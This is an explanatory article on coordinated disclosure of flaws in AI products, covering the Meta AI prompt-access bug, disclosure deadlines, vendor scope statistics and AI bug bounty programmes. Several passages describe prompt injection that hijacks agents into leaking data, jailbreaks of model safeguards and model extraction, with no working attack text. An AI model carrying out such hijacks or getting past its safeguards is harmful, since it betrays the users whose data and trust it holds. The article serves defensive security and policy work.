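# Responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities in AI products and the role of platforms such as HackerOne

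## What a vulnerability in an AI product is and how coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, someone outside a company who finds a weakness in its product reports it privately to the people who can fix it, gives them time to do so, and publishes the details on an agreed date. Software companies and security researchers developed the procedure over some three decades, and many people still call it responsible disclosure. Makers of chatbots, image generators and AI agents have since adopted it, though it suits some problems in their products much better than others.

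### A report to Meta

In late 2024 Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security-testing firm AppSecure, examined Meta AI, Meta's public chatbot and image generator. Users can edit a prompt to get a new answer or picture, and the service assigns each edited item a number. Hodkasia found that Meta's servers did not check whether the person requesting an item owned it. Any logged-in user could supply a different number and receive a stranger's prompt and the model's output. The numbers were easy to guess, so an attacker could have collected other people's conversations in bulk, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025).

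Sandeep, who found the bug, gives the fullest timeline in *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* (2025). He reported it on 26 December 2024. Meta put a temporary fix in place on 24 January 2025, 29 days later, and he confirmed the full fix on 24 April, 119 days after his report. Meta awarded him $10,000 under its bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, and told him it had found no evidence of abuse. The bug became public in July 2025, when he published his account and spoke to the news site TechCrunch. News coverage gave January as the date of the fix, although only the temporary fix was in place by then.

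The case went through the usual steps: discovery, a private report, triage, a fix and publication. Triage means checking whether a report is real, new, serious and within what the company has agreed to accept. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* adds deployment, in which whoever runs the product installs the fix. Meta runs Meta AI on its own servers, so its users had nothing to install. When people run software on their own machines, they may install a fix long after it is ready, and attackers can exploit the vulnerability in the meantime.

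Hodkasia was the finder and Meta was the vendor, the usual term for the product owner who receives a report. Meta paid through Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts disclosure programmes for companies and handles reports or payments. HackerOne is another such platform. Hodkasia and Meta dealt with each other without a coordinator, a go-between that helps when a vendor does not answer, when the finder and vendor fall out, or when several vendors share the problem. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its 2017 guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. CERT/CC advises vendors to initially assume that anyone who sends a report means well.

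Flaws in newer products can have more serious consequences. In September 2026, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), described another flaw that an outside researcher had reported through Meta's bug bounty. The flaw was in Muse, a personal AI agent, and could have let an attacker into a user's dedicated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software.

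### Why the finder waits, and for how long

If Hodkasia had told nobody, the vulnerability would have stayed open until Meta or an attacker found it, and users would have had no reason to be careful. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, vendors stay silent to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some finders stay silent because they hope attackers will never notice the vulnerability. Nobody knows how often attackers fail to notice, because those cases stay hidden.

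He could also have posted everything on the first day, which security people call full disclosure. There is a serious case for this, because customers learn what is wrong with a product they rely on and can press the vendor or protect themselves, and other researchers can check the claim. But until Meta fixed the flaw, anyone who read the post could have read strangers' prompts, and users of a hosted chatbot can do little to protect themselves except stop using it. Between the two extremes, a vendor may warn only its own customers, or a finder may publish a general warning and withhold the technical details.

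Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder delays publication and the vendor promises a repair. A publication deadline holds the vendor to that promise. CERT/CC set an early fixed deadline in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), which said that from 9 October 2000 it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps this rule but allows the date to change when, for example, attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability or a fix requires changing a technical standard.

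Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, is the best-known user of the industry's familiar 90-day disclosure deadline. Before that, its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Project Zero (2019) explains that many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under the 90-day rule and had published only 95 of them without a patch available. One vendor's response time on the same product improved by 40% over seven years.

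These figures come from Project Zero itself and have no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that certain vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, which may account for some of the speed. Still, the change from "over six months, or never" is large, and the deadline seems to be the best explanation.

The obvious objection to publishing an unfixed bug is that it helps attackers. Project Zero's answer was that a typical report describes only one step of a longer attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found a bug of their own. AI has weakened that answer by making attacks easier to build. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that attackers can now work out almost immediately which vulnerability a patch fixes. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and other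 people with similar tools are likely to find the same ones. The team has therefore dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow after a patch and will shorten its disclosure deadline in stages.

Faster attacks could also be a reason not to shorten deadlines. If attackers can exploit a published report within hours, publishing without a fix does more damage than it used to. Silvanovich grants part of this, explaining that the deadline is being cut in stages because vendors warned that a sudden cut would put unfixed bugs in attackers' hands. The vendors also feared that some companies would stop trying if they could not meet the deadline. The case for shorter deadlines depends on how often attackers find the bug themselves during the waiting period. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that this is happening at a rising rate, but gives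 no figure.

| Who publishes | Time from report to publication | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Since October 2000 |
| Project Zero | 90 days | Since 13 November 2026 |
| Project Zero | 60 days | From 2 February 2027 |
| Project Zero | 30 days | From 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Reports made from 1 January 2027 (90 days before that) |

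The Project Zero and Anthropic rows cover bugs that the two report to other vendors, not reports they receive from outsiders about their own AI products. They disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix more severe bugs, while Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a bug does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Both make exceptions. Anthropic sets a seven-day deadline for vulnerabilities already under attack and will negotiate over software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Google let the deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, run to 216 days. Meta's stopgap at 29 days would have met every deadline in the table, but its full fix at 119 days would have missed them all.

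### "Responsible" or "coordinated"

Because of such arguments, many people in the field no longer use the word "responsible". Vendors think it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while finders object to leaving a known vulnerability unfixed. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends "coordinated" because the older term implies a value judgement on which the two sides disagree.

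The newer term, "coordinated disclosure", does not specify who decides when to publish. Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for the arrangement it abandoned, in which the vendor always sets the date. CERT/CC calls its own practice coordinated but publishes after 45 days whether or not the vendor is ready. A finder therefore learns very little from a company's promise of "coordinated disclosure" unless the company also states who sets the date.

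Two international standards describe the vendor's role. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) gives guidelines for receiving reports about possible vulnerabilities and publishing information about the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, 2019) covers the vendor's internal work between those two steps, from checking a report to repairing the product. A vendor that follows only the first may accept reports without having a process to investigate and fix them. BSI's *Cybersecurity multi party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* applies both standards to cases that involve several vendors. A revision of ISO/IEC 29147 has been under way since at least October 2025, when ISO registered the project.

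### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as any condition or behaviour that lets someone break a security policy, written or unwritten. Hodkasia's finding therefore counts even without a published Meta rule that strangers may not read each other's prompts. The CVE programme, which gives vulnerabilities public identifiers so that security tools can track them, has a narrower definition. It requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (keeping data from unauthorised people), integrity (keeping data free of tampering) or availability (keeping the service running).

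"Flaw" is a broader term than "vulnerability". Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use it for conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of any explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define it as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The definitions differ in practice because the second depends heavily on how the vendor describes its own intent. If that description is vague, a finder has little to measure the model's behaviour against. Cattell and colleagues recognise this problem and ask vendors to document intent and scope in detail.

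An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to one. Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard" and distinguish the two terms only by who uses them, security professionals or safety engineers. CERT/CC's test, which is whether someone can break a *security* policy, is more useful for telling them apart.

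A chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose for a common medicine has a flaw and poses a hazard, but this is not a vulnerability because nobody has got past any protection. The hazard becomes an incident when a patient takes the wrong dose and falls ill. The Meta AI bug, by contrast, was a vulnerability whether or not anyone abused it, and Meta found no evidence that anyone had.

### Three groups of AI failure

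*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) analysed how 264 AI vendors handle disclosure. Judging by the vendors' published policies, the failures it describes fall roughly into three groups.

**Breaches of ordinary security goals** include the Meta AI bug. The fault was in the web service around the model, not in the model itself. The service skipped an ownership check, an error that could also occur on the website of a bank or a photo album. This category also includes weaknesses in the software libraries developers use to build models. Cattell and colleagues mention examples in TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used libraries.

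**Attacks on the model.** These attacks exploit the way the model itself works. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system obeys it as an instruction. Another attack, model extraction, led in 2019 to the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. An attacker could collect the scores that Proofpoint's email filter gave to enough sample messages, use them to build a working copy of the filter, and learn from the copy what would get through. The remedy was to give outsiders less information about the scores.

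**Bad output** is anything false, harmful or biased that the model produces. A common example is a hallucination, in which the model confidently states an invented fact. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block, are a borderline case because the user attacks the safeguards but obtains forbidden text or images, not someone else's data. Vendors tend to treat jailbreaks much like other bad output.

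A single case can belong to more than one group. Cattell and colleagues cite a 2023 CVE in which an attack on a language model let an outsider run code on the machine behind it, which is also an ordinary security breach. Vendors nearly always accept reports of broken security goals but accept reports of bad output much less often, so a finder has good reason to describe the result of an attack as well as the method.

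### Where AI strains the procedure

A vendor triages a vulnerability report by repeating the finder's steps and checking for the same result. This is harder with a language model, which may answer the same prompt differently a minute later. Cattell and colleagues add that such models have no clear line between an exploited and a normal state, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. They give the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only require an update to the training data, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is very valuable. Some failures are so severe that one occurrence is enough to show a problem. For less severe failures, the finder needs statistics rather than the single demonstration that is enough for a software bug, and the vendor has to decide what failure rate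 it can accept.

Repair is harder too. Adding an ownership check fixed Hodkasia's bug, but a weakness that a model has learned from its training data has no faulty line of code to correct. The vendor may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its stated purpose. Outsiders usually cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using, so after a change the finder may be unable to reproduce the problem and unable to tell whether the vendor fixed it. Deadlines rely on people being able to recognise a fix. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero has long struggled to agree with vendors on what counts as fixed, even for conventional software, and the team has now stopped making publication depend on it.

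It can also be unclear whom to tell. CERT/CC once published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model misjudge them. No single vendor was responsible for the problem. The method's inventors could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. Piao and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told several makers of commercial language-processing systems about an attack that hid characters in text. The researchers received little response and found that most of the makers had made no fix at the time. A jailbreak may also work on many companies' models. The finder must then notify each company separately, and the first company to publish a fix or a warning may expose the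 others.

Coordinated disclosure is hardest to apply when an AI product causes harm without a security breach. Cattell and colleagues imagine a model that an independent auditor has certified as unbiased and that later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group need to know, and the vendor should have a chance to fix the problem. Coordinated disclosure is meant to provide for both, but the finder and the vendor have no agreed test for whether the model is flawed. A finder can present examples of ordinary error as evidence of bias, and a vendor can dismiss a true report by saying that its system is operating within its limits. They propose an independent panel to settle such disputes. Conventional disclosure usually doesn't need one because people rarely disagree about whether something like a leaked password file is a security problem.

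### The case against special rules

Some researchers doubt that AI flaws need their own rules. In the view that Piao and colleagues call outcome-oriented, whether an attacker has violated a security property matters more than how. If a command makes a system leak sensitive data, the system has a vulnerability, whether the attacker inserted the command into a database query or a prompt. On this view, a vendor that already promises to handle data leaks has also promised to handle those caused by prompts, and a separate list of AI attacks would only go out of date.

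There are good reasons for this view. The Meta AI case went through the old procedure with no special provision for AI. Some of the strains are also less specific to AI than they seem. Any hosted service can change without its users noticing, and Spectre and Meltdown involved more than one vendor. The outcome test also protects finders from a vendor that would dismiss a data leak as "just prompt injection".

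This definition is less useful once a report has been accepted. A vendor that agrees a leak through a prompt is a vulnerability must still decide how many successful attempts out of a hundred make it serious, and how to show that retraining has fixed it. The definition is also little help with bad output. A biased hiring recommendation violates no security property, so on a strict reading there is nothing to disclose. Widening "outcome" to include safety and fairness would bring the definition close to Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw, and vendors would have to specify which outcomes they count.

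## Deciding which AI flaws a programme accepts

A company that invites reports about an AI product has to tell finders the scope of its disclosure programme, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it accepts. The scope affects where finders spend their time, since few will work for weeks on something the company has already refused to pay for. It also determines how much checking the company has to do.

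### What 264 vendors accept

The best evidence on current practice comes from a study that Piao and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They took their list of companies from Gartner, a market-research firm that lists products in nine AI categories, from makers of models to data-science platforms. Merging duplicates left 264 companies. They looked for a policy from each one in security.txt files (a standard way for websites to publish a security contact), on the platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and through web searches.

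The researchers found 168 policies. About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a disclosure programme without payment, and 21 vendors offered only an email address or similar contact. The remaining 96 vendors, or 36%, had no reporting channel. The researchers may have missed a few policies, but a finder would probably have missed the same ones. Only 8% of model makers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms.

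The researchers then split the policies by their headings into 1,011 elements, such as scope, rewards and testing rules, and searched them for AI terms. Just 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws. The team cut what those vendors had written about AI into 422 passages and coded each by theme. Two researchers coded the same 100 passages separately and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

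Piao and colleagues extracted 140 statements from these policies about whether a type of flaw was in or out of scope. The counts are below, with percentages calculated from them.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI system, all kinds* | *29* | *3* | *91%* |
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Authentication | 2 | 0 | 100% |
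| System integrity | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| *AI model, all kinds* | *40* | *18* | *69%* |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (planting bad training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Inference (deducing hidden data from answers) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Adversarial example | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
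| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| *AI features, all kinds* | *25* | *25* | *50%* |
| Policy violation | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Other | 3 | 4 | 43% |

The study's text gives two figures each for harmful output (45% and 42%) and hallucination (17% and 14%). The counts support 45% and 14%.

Vendors accept a flaw most readily when its name describes the damage. Suppose someone sends an email with planted text and the victim's AI assistant forwards private files to the sender. All nine vendors that mention data access would accept this as a data-access flaw, but four of the 14 that mention prompt injection would seem to reject it under that name. The numbers are small, though. Only seven vendors mention hallucination, so one vendor changing its policy would move the share that accept it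 by 14 points. The table also leaves out most vendors because they do not mention AI.

Piao and colleagues sort the whole sample into three profiles. One profile, "proactive", covers the 46 vendors that explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and describe what they want. Another 29 just add AI products or attack names to an existing list. The last eight exclude AI problems from the main programme but provide a form or address for reporting them, with no reward.

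The 115 "silent" vendors have policies that do not mention AI, but they may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, does not mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. Forty-nine of the silent vendors use outside platforms. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI flaws to the categories on their report forms, so a finder may pick one without knowing whether the vendor will accept it.

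The third profile, "restrictive", covers 103 vendors, but 96 of these are the companies with no reporting channel at all, which does not reflect a decision about AI. Only seven vendors refuse AI reports outright. The profiles also don't quite match the study's other totals. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53 companies that address AI in their policies, while the study elsewhere counts 48.

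### How policies have changed, and what vendors pay

Archived policies show that most of these AI rules are recent. The earliest change the researchers found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana followed in 2020 by accepting prompt injection, according to the study, which is surprisingly early because the attack was not widely discussed until after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Seven companies updated their AI rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Over the whole period, the researchers counted 205 changes at 46 vendors. More than half changed what was in scope, and additions outnumbered exclusions two to one.

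No vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of model extraction until Google and Microsoft did in 2023, although researchers published the first such attack in 2016 and the Proofpoint case received its CVE in 2019. Some vendors may have accepted these reports earlier under general terms.

Policies that mention AI are more complete in other ways. About 88% state what is in scope, compared with 49% of the rest, and 65% give a response time, compared with 31%. This is probably because companies with experienced security teams write fuller policies and also think of AI sooner.

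Only 33 bounty programmes published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list as for other bugs, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional vulnerability.

Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to check whether vendors accept reports about the problems people encounter. Of its 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024, 320 involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of those, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems.

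This gap exists partly because journalists and members of the public supply the database's incidents, and they are more likely to notice a chatbot's racist answer than a security hole that a vendor quietly closed. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through a separate safety channel and share the data with outside researchers, though they do not conclude that bounties should cover these problems. Their recommendation seems right, because there would otherwise be no channel for a large share of the harm people report.

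### Testing the reasons for exclusion

Vendors that exclude AI flaws usually give one of four reasons. The study found eight vendors that cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven that called the behaviour expected, five that objected to problems they could not reproduce, and two that said they could not patch the flaw. (Four more, GitHub among them, judged the risk low enough to live with.)

Vendors can reasonably reject some reports as "expected behaviour". Piao and colleagues compare AI models with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. Similarly, a model that writes a rude poem on request has not malfunctioned. But Cattell and colleagues ask vendors for a detailed statement of intent, and a vendor without one may decide what behaviour it expects only after a report arrives.

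Experts and governments can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak, as they did in June 2026 over Anthropic's model Fable 5, which had guardrails against use in cyberattacks. After an outside research paper described ways past the guardrails, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and says she was the only outside expert to read the paper, disputed that it described a jailbreak. By her account, the prompt was only "fix this code" (Lyons, 2026). If so, the model was doing a normal programming job, because fixing code requires finding what is wrong with it. Anthropic later said that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026).

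The demand for impact is more useful because the finder must show who could be harmed. Google has relied on it to exclude jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. Google (2023) also excluded harmful answers that anyone could already find online. Both rules work well for trivial jailbreaks but badly when the potential victims do not use the product. If someone gets a model to explain how to spread a disease, no other user's account is affected, but many people could catch the disease. OpenAI and Anthropic implicitly accept this, since both pay for such jailbreaks in separate programmes.

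The staff who check reports have trouble reproducing some of the flaws. Brown and Jaycox describe clear reports, some with video, that Google could not reproduce because closely related models answer differently or because the tuning had changed. When a prompt fails, the staff cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the finder is mistaken, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries.

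Attacks that work only some of the time are less of a problem for attackers, because they can keep trying. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If an attacker plants the text on a web page that 1,000 people's AI agents read, it will hijack about 100 of them. A vendor can reasonably ask how often an attack worked, but refusing everything that fails on the first try would leave some serious attacks unreported.

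That leaves flaws that the vendor says it cannot fix. In 2024 OpenAI told finders on Bugcrowd that model safety issues did not suit a bounty because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Brown and Jaycox add that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, a rule that is hard to apply to jailbreaks because it is hard to say when two are the same. These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, since a company could go on paying without making the product much safer.

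The difficulty of fixing AI flaws is a poor reason to refuse reports of them. OpenAI asked people to send model problems through a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model. If a vendor can't fix a weakness, its customers have even more need to know about it, because they will have to protect themselves. Many AI flaws can be fixed. Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to reduce the problem, a rate similar to that for its bug reports in general. However, jailbreaks were out of scope, so these figures are little evidence of how fixable jailbreaks are.

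### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded jailbreaks, hallucinations and anything else about the content of prompts and answers, unless the finder could show a separate security impact. On 25 March 2026, the company opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, alongside its security bounty. The new programme covers three areas of abuse and safety risks that could do real harm even if they do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026).

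1. Agents, meaning products that browse, write code or use other services for the user. OpenAI accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. It also accepts cases where an agent performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful actions if the finder can show plausible and material harm. Connections made through MCP, a protocol that links agents to email, databases and other software, are in scope.
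2. OpenAI's proprietary information, including model output that reveals protected details of how its models reason.
3. Account and platform integrity, such as ways to get around a ban or defeat the controls against automated use.

The second area protects OpenAI's trade secrets more than anyone's safety. The third has more to do with safety, since spammers and fraudsters also need ways to evade bans. The first is the important addition for users, because a finder no longer has to argue that a hijacked agent is a conventional security hole.

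For hijacking and data theft through planted text, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. Finders therefore have a clear target, and the company's staff know when they can stop trying to reproduce a report. But the threshold also excludes some dangerous attacks, such as a hijack that works 30% of the time, which would catch about 300 of every 1,000 agents that read the text. It is unclear whether OpenAI would accept such a report under another heading, because the clause on other harmful actions covers only those "not listed above", and hijacking is listed. The 50% requirement doesn't apply to the other categories, although SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* notes that the top reward of $7,500 is for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with recommended steps or mitigations.

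Jailbreaks remain out of scope, as do other ways around the content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI's examples are rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may still pay for a flaw outside the three areas if the finder shows a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition brings back the old objection about fixability. Someone who proves that a model gives worse advice to one group of users, but can't say what OpenAI should change, may not qualify.

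The safety and security teams can move a report from one programme to the other, depending on its scope and on which team owns the problem, so a finder who picks the wrong form does not lose the report. OpenAI states that if users can reach features or data beyond their permissions, the report belongs in the security bounty. The boundary is still easy to misread. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, listed this problem among those the safety programme would reward.

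An agent that hands over a user's files could plausibly belong in either programme, and the choice could matter a lot to the finder. When the safety bounty opened with a maximum of $7,500, the security bounty paid up to $100,000. OpenAI has since raised the security maximum to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Typical payments were much closer together. Quinn reports that the safety bounty paid two rewards in its first few days, averaging $500, while the security bounty had averaged about $591 over the previous three months. Two payments are too few to show how the safety bounty would treat finders over time.

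### Google's single price list

Google used to handle AI problems under a wider programme for abuse of its products. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that two Google managers admitted the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". In October 2025, Google gave AI its own reward programme.

Google's new rules focus on what an attack does to a victim. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists, among others, attacks that change someone's account or data, leak sensitive information without approval, steal a model's parameters, or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. The reward depends on both the damage and the product. Reporting a flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini and up to $15,000 in a standard one such as AI Studio. Bonuses can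 raise the top reward to $30,000, according to McDade's (2025) *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

SecurityWeek reports that prompt injection is out of scope, while TechRadar reports that it is in scope. Both can be right if the exclusion covers instructions that users type into their own session, but not planted text that changes or leaks someone else's data. Finders shouldn't have to work this out for themselves, and a sentence saying who the victim must be would explain the rule better than the name of the attack does.

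Like OpenAI, Google pays nothing under this programme for jailbreaks or other content problems and sends people to the feedback tools inside its products. It has a neater way to handle reports that could count as either abuse or security problems. One panel checks both reward lists and pays the highest amount either allows, so the finder loses no money if Google classifies the report differently.

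Google's figures suggest that a programme with a good scope still has to work to attract good reports. Google paid a little over $50,000 for generative AI reports in the first year. In April 2025, it invited selected researchers to a live AI hacking event in Tokyo, which produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is about eight times the payout from the first year of open reporting, though the comparison is not a clean test because Google chose the participants.

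### Private bounties for jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for certain jailbreaks through separate programmes that finders must apply to join. These programmes cover biological threats, where a working jailbreak could do far more damage than one that produces a rude answer.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs on HackerOne and tests Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for blocking jailbreaks. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, compared with $25,000 in 2025. Accepted testers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current safeguards, which they may use only for this testing. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round in which testers attacked safeguards before their public deployment, which gave the company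 a chance to repair them first.

OpenAI has run a series of similar challenges. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required testers to get answers to ten questions. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut this to five and offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the challenge a continuing private programme, doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6.

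To win OpenAI's GPT-5.5 challenge, a tester needed a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that made the model answer all five questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance of getting each answer, it would get all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and all ten in the older challenges 11% of the time. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a general technique that works reliably across a wide range of prompts, and pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. OpenAI's test is easier to judge, but Anthropic's can reward a dangerous technique that fails on one question. Anthropic's testers do, however, have to trust the company's private grading.

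The condition deals with the problems that led Google to exclude jailbreaks. A company doesn't have to pay for every small trick, and it can judge submissions against a fixed set of questions. Someone trying to build a weapon would also need help with many steps, so a technique that works on every question is more worrying than one lucky answer. The weakness is that a narrow jailbreak might reveal the single step an attacker was missing, and someone could also combine several prompts. For GPT-5, OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers by combining prompts. The GPT-5.5 terms drop this prize and allow only smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion.

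Neither company explains in its terms why testers must be invited, but the most likely reason is that the material itself is dangerous. A successful report contains the model's answers as well as the method for getting them, and even the questions may help an attacker. Vetting also helps the company distinguish a tester who asks about pathogens from someone who wants to use one. The drawback is that the company chooses who tests its product, and a capable researcher with no track record may not get in.

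Participants also give up the right to publish. Anthropic lets them reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without its permission they may not disclose:

- any jailbreak or vulnerability, even one that Anthropic has resolved
- the test questions
- details of the safeguards or the models under test
- who else is taking part

OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5.5 covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither set of terms gives a date after which participants may speak, so both provide for private reporting but not for the publication that follows it in coordinated disclosure. Google's ordinary bounty differs sharply, and Brown and Jaycox sum up its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence".

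Companies have a good case for keeping a working biological jailbreak secret, because nobody needs the exact prompt to protect themselves and a repair that stops one version may not stop the next. Secrecy about the results is much harder to justify. Anthropic does not report on its programme page how many people have taken part, how long they have spent or how many jailbreaks they have found. OpenAI did not disclose in its July announcement whether anyone had jailbroken GPT-5.5. An unclaimed prize could mean that the safeguards are strong or that hardly anyone tried, and outsiders cannot tell which. Both companies could publish the number of testers, hours and successes without helping an attacker.

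Secrecy agreements also bind only the people who sign them. Outsiders got past Fable 5's guardrails within days of its release, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Other companies pay for jailbreaks too. The AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading companies' models (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

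After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began to move beyond the universal test. It opened a HackerOne programme for possible cyber jailbreaks in that model and published a draft framework for rating their severity. Quartz reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on an industry version with four measures: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. A scale like this could give a narrow but dangerous jailbreak a suitably high rating. It would also help with cases like "fix this code", because the first measure covers whether the user gained anything that the model was supposed to withhold.

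### Writing a scope

A programme's owner first chooses whether to describe flaws by their effects or by the names of attacks. Effects are the better starting point because a phrase such as "any way to read another customer's data" does not go out of date. Attack names are still useful as examples if the owner explains them. Microsoft, for instance, says adversarial inputs produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", which gives a finder something to test.

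The owner then has to decide whether to accept, pass on or refuse reports it won't pay for, and finders need to know which. A shop whose customer-service assistant runs on another company's model could pay for any attack that exposes a customer's details or changes an order without consent. It could take reports of wrong or biased advice about refunds through an unpaid form that its product team reads. If a jailbreak also works on the underlying model, the shop should forward the report to the model's maker, or at least name the maker so that the finder can do so. Piao and colleagues recommend this because finders often can't tell whose model a product uses. The shop could safely refuse reports that the assistant swears when a user asks it to.

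If a programme sets a minimum success rate for the attacks it accepts, that threshold should depend on the potential harm. A 50% success rate may be a reasonable threshold for an agent that posts a silly comment, but it is far too high for one that can empty a bank account. The programme's owner could lower the threshold as the potential damage rises and allow exceptions for rare but serious cases.

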